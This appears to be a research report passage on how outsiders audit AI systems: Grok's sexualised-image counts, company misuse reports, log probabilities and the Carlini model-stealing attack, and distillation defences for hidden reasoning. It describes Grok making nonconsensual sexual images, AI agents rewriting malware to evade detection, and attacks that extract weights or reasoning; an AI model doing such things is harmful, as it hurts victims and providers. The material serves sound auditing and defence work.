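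Other rules hinder misuse monitoring even when the API works properly. New videos can take 48 hours to appear, by which time TikTok has usually made its moderation decisions and a rumour may have peaked. In 2023, researchers at the University of Bath and elsewhere objected to a term that required API users to refresh their data at least every fifteen days and delete anything no longer available. The term protects people who take down their own posts, but it also requires researchers to destroy their copy of the evidence when TikTok or the fraudster removes a fraudulent video.

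### Counting Grok's images

Outsiders can still measure some misuse of AI on platforms, and in January 2026 two groups did so in detail. xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X. Users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December, many users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis.

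Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made one of the counts for the *New York Times* in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. According to data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the January images through two AI models, one to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which would be about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million.

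The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued over earlier research, used a smaller random sample. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), it drew 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly over 11 days and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the estimated total is just over three million sexualised images.

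The two estimates differ mainly because they count different things. CCDH included men and children as well as women, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. The *Times* counted only women and used cautious thresholds. Sampling error explains almost none of the difference, since it is less than one percentage point either way on CCDH's 65%. It matters more for the figure that drew most attention, CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 found in its sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging a person's age.

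Better access would have changed what the groups could count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests and did not establish consent. Its count of three million therefore includes some images that adults requested of themselves, and perhaps some of people who do not exist. With the requests and originals, CCDH could have estimated how many images showed real people who had not agreed, how many separate victims there were, and how often Grok refused. Neither group's count includes images made in Grok's own app and website, where users kept making sexual images in private after X restricted the public account. xAI's records could also have shown what happened there.

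The counts also required a fair sample of Grok's posts. CCDH's 20,000 images would cost only about $100 at the per-post price X introduced the following month. But a random sample requires either a full list of posts to draw from, which would cost about $23,000 at the same rate, or a search function that returns posts evenly. TikTok's API shows that researchers cannot assume a search function will do this.

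X began restricting the feature on 8 January, two weeks before either group published, so their figures did not prompt the first restrictions. But the figures gave regulators who had already opened investigations an idea of the scale. CCDH also found that 29% of the sexualised images of minors in its sample remained accessible after X acted. A company has little reason to publish this kind of follow-up about itself.

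### Misuse that only the company can see

Grok's case was unusual because the chatbot posted its answers in public. Most people use AI models in private, and someone who asks a chatbot to write malware or a fraudulent email leaves a record only in the company's conversation logs. Outsiders learn about such cases mostly through the threat reports that AI companies choose to publish.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared in September and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, and work on biological and conventional weapons. In one case, a group of what were probably Russian state spies used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group broke into companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to pages carrying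 malware. When security software detected one of the group's programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer recognised it.

OpenAI's report of 8 October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two influence campaigns. Russian operators secretly ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, and its local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

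| Case | What outsiders could check | What only the company could see |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage with Claude | The hotel Wi-Fi method, which Microsoft had described in July 2026; traces on victims' own computers | How much of the work Claude did, and how much the operators did themselves |
| Russian front centre in Latin America | The centre's publications; press coverage of its forgeries; official denials | The operators' reports to their superior |
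| Iranian fake journalists | Published articles, once someone had identified the outlets | Prompts, drafts and the accounts' links to Iran |

The Russian case in Latin America shows how much the logs can add. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one report, they described forging an email from a Peruvian education authority and sending it to schools. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine and mention Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but readers of those stories could not have known about the report. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI needed public evidence as well as the logs to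 judge the campaign's effect.

Reporters can check the public side of a case when the company discloses enough detail. OpenAI named none of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, but NPR, the American public broadcaster, identified two, the community section of Daily Kos and the Middle East Monitor. Two months earlier, OpenAI had linked a supposed Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, to a Russian campaign. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman whom the institute listed as an author and found that she did not know about the listing. Other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the site without knowing it. Fortune also used the Internet Archive to show that the site had published nothing before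 October 2025. Publishers and platforms that block the Archive's crawlers make it harder to check a site's history in future cases.

Outsiders with other evidence have corrected a company's assessment before. OpenAI had relied on what it could see when it rated a Russian campaign's impact, and it based the rating on partnerships that were probably fictional. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the company acknowledged that independent researchers and VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had cast doubt on those partnerships.

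Neither company's report can show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A rise in published cases could be due to more misuse, better detection or a larger investigations team. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. That is reassuring if its detection works well on those models, but outsiders can't tell whether there were no attacks or Anthropic missed them.

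### Why the logs stay closed

Companies have good reason not to open their logs to anyone who asks. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and legal trouble, often in more detail than they would give a friend. Deleting names and email addresses does not make such text anonymous, because a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job may together identify the writer. Logs of misuse can also contain stolen data, working malware or details about victims.

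A copyright case has tested how far privacy justifies withholding chatbot conversations. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It and other publishers sought 120 million ChatGPT conversations to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their work. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. It later asked to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

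In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges accepted that users had real privacy interests, but considered them sufficiently protected because the sample was small relative to OpenAI's total, identifying details would be removed and a court order limited who could see the material. They also found that conversations without any copied articles were relevant to OpenAI's defence. Measuring misuse similarly requires conversations without any misuse, because nobody can calculate a rate from the bad cases alone.

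A random sample of that size would be useful for estimating how common a type of misuse is, but nearly useless for finding a particular campaign. If one conversation in a million involved a serious attempt at fraud, 20 million conversations would contain about 20 such attempts, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But suppose OpenAI holds 20 billion conversations, 1,000 of them from one group of operators. The sample takes one conversation in a thousand, so on average it would include one of the group's, without the account details that connect it to the others. The publishers' lawyers are also not allowed to use the material for such research. The order shows only that a company can release logs to its opponents under strict conditions when a court requires it.

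### Whether the companies can do it alone

AI companies can fairly reply that they see far more than any outsider. They have the prompts, payment details and network addresses, and can recognise the same operator behind several accounts. They also warn one another. Anthropic, for example, shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This includes technical traces, such as the addresses of malicious servers, that other companies can use to search their own systems for the same attacker. Such sharing is better for stopping a known attacker quickly than anything a university could offer.

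Each company sees only the part of a campaign that uses its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use several AI models at different stages. A campaign might write its posts with one company's model, make its videos with another's and publish on a third company's platform. Companies narrow these gaps when they share information, but an operator can also run a downloaded model on private computers, where no company has logs. The only evidence is then what the operator publishes, which can be found only through platform data.

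The companies that see the most misuse do not necessarily act soon, either. The earliest article by one of the fake Iranian journalists dates from July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's report, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. xAI had every request users sent to Grok. When the *Times* asked about the images, neither xAI nor X responded, and the only public comment Conger and colleagues found from X's head of product during the surge was about record engagement.

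Sharing indicators of misuse between companies also leaves the public to trust the companies' own claims about how much misuse they catch. The recipients are competitors, but they publish similar threat reports and have little to gain by challenging each other's claims.

The companies' own investigators also need outside evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources among the places its team gets leads. Some of those leads begin when a researcher notices a cluster of odd accounts on a platform, and such researchers now have much less data to search.

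## Log probabilities: what they reveal and what their removal costs

Outsiders who cannot see a company's conversation logs can still send questions to its model and study the answers. For several years, some APIs returned log probabilities along with the text, so a single request showed how likely the model had been to answer differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 models do not return these numbers. Auditors of such models have to estimate the probabilities by collecting hundreds or thousands of answers.

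### From logits to probabilities

At each step, a language model computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and a formula known as the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. In a vocabulary of n tokens, the token with logit zᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = e^zᵢ ÷ (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

Suppose a model that screens loan applications has only three possible output tokens, with logits of 2 for "approve", 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "refer". Raising e (about 2.718) to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each number by that sum gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They equal the logits minus 2.41, the logarithm of the sum, so the gaps between tokens are the same as in the logits.

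A customer who sees only the word "approve" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 66% or 99%. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced log probabilities to Google's customers with a similar case. The model had to classify a lukewarm remark about a restaurant, and the API returned log probabilities of −0.0214 for "Neutral" (97.9%), −4.8219 for "Positive" (0.8%) and −5.6293 for "Negative" (0.4%). Customers could ask for up to 20 alternatives for each token. The same numbers help anyone training a student model to copy the original, because the student would learn from this example that "Positive" was more than twice as likely as "Negative".

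### How the numbers expose a model's width

Log probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. Just before it computes the logits, a model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, called the hidden state, h. The number d is the model's width. The final layer is a matrix of weights, W, with a row of d numbers for each token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adds up the results, so the full list of logits is Wh. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

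A toy model has a width of 2 and four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). An outsider sends it three prompts and sees only the last column of this table.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3 |

The logits for C equal those for B minus those for A in every position. The logits for any further prompt will also be some combination of those for A and B, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The outsider can conclude that the width is 2 without seeing a hidden state.

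In general, the outsider puts the logits for many prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix. That matrix equals W multiplied by a matrix of hidden states, so its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most d. With more than d varied prompts, the rank normally equals d. Log probabilities also work, because they differ from the logits by one constant per prompt, which disappears when the outsider subtracts one token's value from all the rest.

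*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this argument into an attack. Because real outputs contain rounding errors, no column is an exact combination of the others, so the team looked for the point at which new prompts added almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, that point came after slightly more than 2,048 prompts. On five of six open models, the estimated width was off by at most one. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the team found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

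With OpenAI's permission, the team then attacked five of its models. No commercial API returned full lists of logits, but the team could reconstruct them by combining many partial outputs. For under $20, it recovered the entire final layer of two small, older models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the exact width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths and asked the team not to publish them. The team did not extract the final layers of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions, which it estimated would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

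The attack reaches only the final layer, which is a small part of the model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, that layer holds 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion version it holds about 0.4%. The attack recovers the layer only up to an unknown transformation, because many different pairs of W and h produce the same logits. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. The main secret at risk was the model's width, from which a rival could roughly estimate its total size.

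The attack used log probabilities together with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. It worked against Google's PaLM-2 as well as OpenAI's models. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, both companies changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing log probabilities alone would not have been enough, because the team could still recover logits from an API that offered only logit bias, at roughly ten times the cost. They proposed, among other remedies, blocking requests that use both features, which would have left log probabilities available to auditors.

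### What providers return now

| Models | Log probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning turned off |
| Google's Gemini 3 generation | Not available |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Still available, according to one user |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Not available |
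| Open-weight models | Available from common serving software |

OpenAI added log probabilities to its main chat API on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that they have been missing from its reasoning models since the first, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The changelog entries for o1-preview and GPT-5 do not mention the omission. Customers found out from an error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

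From GPT-5.1 onwards, customers could turn reasoning off, and OpenAI made an unannounced exception for requests that did so. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned log probabilities with reasoning off, although some requests for two or more alternatives ended in a server error. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI now tells developers to remove log probabilities from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return them. OpenAI also stopped customers from changing Astra's temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. These restrictions leave auditors with the least information about the models whose abilities worry them most.

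Google has reversed its position on offering log probabilities through the Gemini API. In July 2025 Dong advertised them as a way to see into the model's decisions, and wrote that its reasoning was "no longer a black box". Around 24 October, users of the API began getting an error when they requested log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users describe the change and say they could not find an announcement of it. One of them discovered that the feature still worked through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

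Vertex AI customers later lost this feature too. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that log probabilities stopped from one day to the next for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply, which gave no reason, was that the feature was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

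Anthropic's API has no setting for log probabilities. According to a third-party guide, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model of that name also rejects temperature and two similar settings.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main exception. Hugging Face's serving software returns log probabilities for the tokens a model generates, as a user explains in *Add scores output from TGI*. It can also return them for the tokens in the prompt if the operator allows it. An auditor with enough computing power can run the model privately and read every logit.

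### Why they disappeared

Only the changes that followed the attack by Carlini and colleagues have a documented link to copying. They protected the models' final layer and width. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum mentions distillation. Preventing distillation would be a sensible motive for withholding log probabilities, but withholding them does not stop it. Anthropic has reported large copying campaigns against Claude in which the copiers had only text to work with.

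OpenAI's error message describes a limitation without explaining it, but a technical explanation is plausible. Suppose a model reasons before it decides on a loan, and the reasoning favours approval in seven runs out of ten and refusal in the other three. The reasoning has already determined the decision by the time the model writes it, so the chosen word has a probability close to 100% in every run. The log probability of that word therefore doesn't reflect the true refusal rate of 30%. Calculating that rate exactly would require adding up the probability of refusal over every possible reasoning trace. Log probabilities for the trace itself would be more informative, but they would also expose text that OpenAI hides.

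This explanation fits OpenAI's pattern fairly well, because log probabilities are available again when reasoning is off. It fits Google's less well, because users received log probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro until Google withdrew them, so the company was evidently able to supply them.

Google may have left log probabilities out of a newer API partly to simplify it. The user LossFunctionary asked about the omission in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* and was told that Google had streamlined the API to return a single best answer. Limited capacity may also have been a reason. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of an earlier Gemini model reported reaching the daily limit on requests for log probabilities after three calls.

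Other explanations are guesses. One user in the GPT-5 thread thinks OpenAI stopped offering log probabilities because it was already running a separate calculation to keep its special control tokens out of the published numbers. Users who lost log probabilities for Gemini 3 wondered whether the cause was simply a move from preview to full release.

### Detecting a changed or substituted model

A provider can alter a model without changing its name. Customers' software may then behave differently, and published results may no longer apply to the model people use. An auditor can catch such changes by sending the same short prompt every day and comparing the log probabilities of the first token.

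Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 60% to 61%. An auditor who sees only the text needs about 37,500 answers from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change by the usual statistical standards. An auditor who sees log probabilities can measure the change directly, as a rise of 0.0165. Log probabilities also fluctuate when the model stays the same, because of differences in hardware and in how servers group requests. If those fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.02, the auditor needs about 23 requests before the update and 23 after.

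Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They requested one output token and compared the average log probability of each candidate token over time. The method detected changes as small as one further training step, and it cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Such a test cannot identify what changed, and a software update that makes no practical difference can trigger it, so the auditor still has to test the model's behaviour.

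A more serious suspicion is that a hosting company sells access to a large open-weight model but answers some requests with a smaller or compressed version, which costs less to run. Because the real weights are public, an auditor can compute the log probabilities on a private machine and compare them with those the host returns. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways to detect this substitution. Tests based only on text had trouble with compressed models and with hosts that substituted another model for only some requests. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence where the host supplied them. No equivalent check exists for GPT-6 or Gemini, because nobody outside their developers has a reference copy.

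### Calibration and bias

Log probabilities also let an auditor check whether a model's confidence is justified. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, for example, are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the average gap between probability and accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 0.7 percentage points after the initial training on text and 7.4 points after the further training that turned GPT-4 into an assistant. Users therefore had more reason to check the confidence of the finished product than that of the initial model.

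Companies that build on these models use log probabilities for the same purpose. Dong suggests accepting a classification only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, or passing it to a person when the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. The developer who started the GPT-5 thread had used log probabilities to judge the reliability of answers based on retrieved documents, and had to drop the check when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. The check was imperfect because, in a long answer, a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased a true statement in several ways.

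Log probabilities can greatly reduce the number of requests needed in a discrimination audit. The loan audit described earlier needed about 7,700 requests to distinguish a refusal rate of 10% from one of 12%. Each answer was either a refusal or an approval, so most of the requests were needed to average out random variation. With log probabilities, the auditor can send each application twice, once under a name typical of each group, ask for a one-word decision and read off the probability of "refuse".

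Suppose the two probabilities differ by 2 percentage points on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across applications. The standard formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 2² = 49 applications, or 98 requests. Sending the same application under both names also helps an auditor who has only text, but it saves few requests when chance plays a large part in each answer. The calculation assumes that the model gives its decision in its first word. If the model reasons first, the auditor has to go back to counting answers.

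### Estimating rare outputs

Sampled text is least efficient for measuring behavior that a model almost never shows, but such behavior matters when the model has many users. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will occur about 1,000 times daily if customers send 10 million requests a day that could prompt it.

The chance of not seeing an output of probability p in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p when p is small. For p = 0.0001, that is about 30,000 answers. One sighting shows that the model can produce the output but gives a poor estimate of how often it does. Estimating the frequency with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 sightings, or about a million answers.

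Log probabilities directly give the chance that a model will produce a specified output. Suppose the output has five tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, each based on the tokens before it. The chance of the whole output is the product of these, 0.0001. The model can compute all five probabilities in one pass through the text, without generating the output.

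An auditor needs log probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, but most commercial APIs return them only for text that the model writes. OpenAI once let customers score their own text by combining two settings, but Carlini and colleagues note that it stopped allowing this in 2023. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is a poor substitute because a rare output usually contains a token too unlikely to appear on the list.

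The published probabilities may also differ from how often users see each token. A participant in *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1* says that OpenAI removes special tokens and rescales the rest. In the GPT-5.2 thread, a user reports that earlier GPT-5 models accepted only a top_p value of 0.98. This setting limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability. A token outside that group can have a measurable probability but never appear in an answer.

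An even larger difficulty is that a behaviour is rarely a single string of words. A model can explain how to make a poison in countless ways, and the log probability of one explanation sets only a minimum for the chance that the model will give any of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to overcome the shortage of samples by estimating how likely each of a limited set of prompts is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict whether the behaviour will appear across many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. When the behaviour is a specific output, log probabilities provide the small probabilities this method needs. For broader behaviours, the auditor must sample many responses to each prompt.

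### Auditing from text alone

Many audits do not need log probabilities. A model's text output is enough to find out whether the model often gives wrong medical advice, refuses harmless questions or answers differently in another language. The output also shows what users receive after any filters are applied.

Text can reveal some substitutions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from commercial hosts with answers from the original weights of four Llama models. They used about ten answers per prompt and a statistical test that measures how much two collections of text differ. Eleven of the 31 hosted versions produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's originals. The test worked with far fewer samples than the one-token example above would suggest, because whole answers contain more information than single tokens. In trials with deliberately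 altered models, it typically detected about three-quarters of the alterations.

An auditor without log probabilities can still test calibration by asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that for models trained as assistants, these stated percentages were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the average error. Losing log probabilities therefore hampers calibration tests less than it hampers searches for small changes or rare outputs. But a provider could train a model to state sensible percentages, and the auditor would have no second measure to compare them with.

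Auditors can still measure rare behaviours from text if they can pay for the samples. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. A request with a 500-token prompt, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer costs about 2.5 cents, so 30,000 requests cost $750. A university could afford that for one prompt, but the same test on 1,000 prompts would cost $750,000. Testing a single prompt for a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would cost $75,000. A company could also mistake an auditor who sends one prompt 30,000 times for someone trying to copy its model.

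## Hidden reasoning: protection against copying and loss to evaluators

An evaluator can learn things from a model's reasoning trace that neither the answer nor a log probability would reveal. In the loan audit, for example, the trace might show the model guessing an applicant's ethnicity from a name. Rivals want the same text for training, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI give customers summaries or encrypted versions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to restrict what customers can do with the encrypted versions.

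### From readable traces to encrypted blocks

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 with full reasoning traces in January 2025, and Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full traces a month later. In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 models with summaries, and Anthropic began summarising longer traces with Claude 4.

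Summaries created a problem because a model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning, but many developers' programs store the conversation themselves and send all of it back with each request. The company therefore has to give customers reasoning that they can return but not read. *Thinking encryption*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes how this works for Claude. The API puts the full reasoning in an encrypted field called the signature, and uses that field to verify that Claude wrote the text when the customer sends it back. The customer may also receive a readable summary or, according to Anthropic's documentation, an empty text field, for the same price.

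Encryption keeps customers from reading the reasoning, but the model still has to read it. Copiers can therefore manipulate the model into repeating it, as they did in the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Restricting how customers reuse encrypted reasoning is a response to this weakness.

### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic calls its restriction "preserved thinking". Its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, describes two checks on each block of reasoning that a customer returns. The first checks that everything before the block, including the developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions and every earlier message, is the same as when Claude wrote the block. The second checks that the block belongs to the model now reading it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that older models cannot read newer models'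 reasoning, and that reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that made the original request.

Suppose a bank's program sends Claude a question about a loan application and gives it a tool for looking up credit records. Claude reasons about the application and requests the record. The API sends the program this request and an encrypted block. The program adds the credit record to the end of the conversation and returns everything. Both checks succeed, and Claude continues with access to its earlier reasoning.

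If the program also changes the applicant's name in the first message, the first check fails and the API can reject the request with an error. The developer can instead choose to drop the affected block. The request then goes through, but Anthropic warns that the model will not see the reasoning in that block.

The checks apply by default to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and 许 lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as the models that have them. An evaluator with an older account may therefore have more freedom than one with a newer account.

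OpenAI has a similar rule. Its API automatically drops any reasoning that follows an edited message, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). Anthropic's error alerts an evaluator to the problem, but an evaluator who does not know OpenAI's rule could run a whole experiment without realising that the model had lost its reasoning.

### What the companies' figures measure

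Both companies published figures on their defences in autumn 2026.

| Company | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Student's score on a coding benchmark | 80.4% after training on full traces, 71.8% after summaries |
| Anthropic | Reasoning taken by copiers | 90 to 99% less than before |
| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
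| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from the current request | 22.9% before, 0.9% after |

许 reports the coding scores of student models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces solved 402 of the 500 real open-source software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries solved 359. The 43-problem gap directly measures what a copier loses when a company shows summaries, at least for coding. O’Shei reports that OpenAI found a difference in the same direction for coding and defensive security work.

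The two scores do not show what share of the gain from copying was removed by summarising the traces, because that also depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 60%, full traces added 20.4 percentage points and summaries added 11.8, so summarising removed about 42% of the gain. If it started at 70%, summarising removed about 83%. In either case, the student trained on summaries still solved almost nine-tenths as many problems as the one trained on full traces.

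Anthropic's second figure concerns real copying campaigns. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying copiers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls this early evidence. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so a copier who switched to a method it could not detect would also lower the count.

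Cutting the data available to copiers by 99% does not necessarily cut their benefit by 99%. If they had been taking a billion tokens of reasoning a month, they would still get between 10 and 100 million, or 4,000 to 40,000 traces at 2,500 tokens each. Academic experiments have trained student models on about 10,000 examples. 许 also reports Anthropic's own warning that copiers may switch to models with weaker defences.

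OpenAI's figures come from an internal test in which attackers tried to make its models reveal protected reasoning. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that OpenAI used six attack models, and that their success rate fell by a factor of 270 for earlier requests and 25 for current ones. The figures show that the new defences stop the attacks in the test, but they don't measure how often real copiers succeed or how well a student model would learn from whatever got through.

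A low success rate is also less of an obstacle to someone who can try many times. If the 0.9% rate held for 10,000 separate attempts, about 90 would succeed. A copier who worked out why those 90 succeeded could then raise the rate, unless OpenAI noticed first.

### What a copier can do without the traces

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested what happens when a company withholds the reasoning altogether. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts covering maths, code and general instructions. Jiang then altered the answers in nine ways, trained a student on each version and compared these students with one trained on the unaltered answers.

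Most of the defences had little effect. The student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4% in maths, slightly more than the 67.8% scored by the one trained on the originals. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but barely changed its maths or coding. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, cutting the maths score to 31.4%, but it did not hurt the student's coding, probably because a finished program contains most of the steps needed to solve the problem.

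The maths result may exaggerate how well hiding reasoning protects a model. Jiang turned off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the defence removed the working from the answer itself. A customer who asked for a derivation would have received only a number, so no company could sell the defended model as a maths tutor. The student scored 31.4% after training on these bare answers, while another experiment measured the same model at 71.2% on the same benchmark before any such training. The scoring may have differed, but the comparison suggests that the training made the student worse at maths. A copier would notice this and stop, so the 31.4% score does not measure how much ability the defence kept from the copier.

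Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) report the 71.2% figure in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They trained student models on synthetic reasoning traces, which another model wrote to fit the questions, answers and summaries that a commercial API reveals. When the target was GPT-5.4 mini, a Llama student scored 52.4% in maths after training on synthetic traces, compared with 16.4% after training on OpenAI's summaries and answers alone.

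Some of that gain may have come from DeepSeek's R1, because the model that wrote the synthetic traces had learned from R1's reasoning. A second comparison controls for this better because its only real traces came from a much weaker model. A student trained directly on that model's reasoning scored 19.7% on science and maths exam questions, while a student trained on synthetic traces based on GPT-5.4 mini's outputs scored 31.6%. The extra ability probably came from GPT-5.4 mini, even though nobody outside OpenAI had seen its reasoning.

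The results from Anthropic and from Zhang and colleagues are compatible. Hiding the exact traces makes copying less effective or more laborious, but a determined copier can regain some of the lost effectiveness. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies the attacker. They want developers to state how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has and which API features it can use. Without these details, an outside auditor cannot tell whether a defence that passed its test would work against a better-equipped copier.

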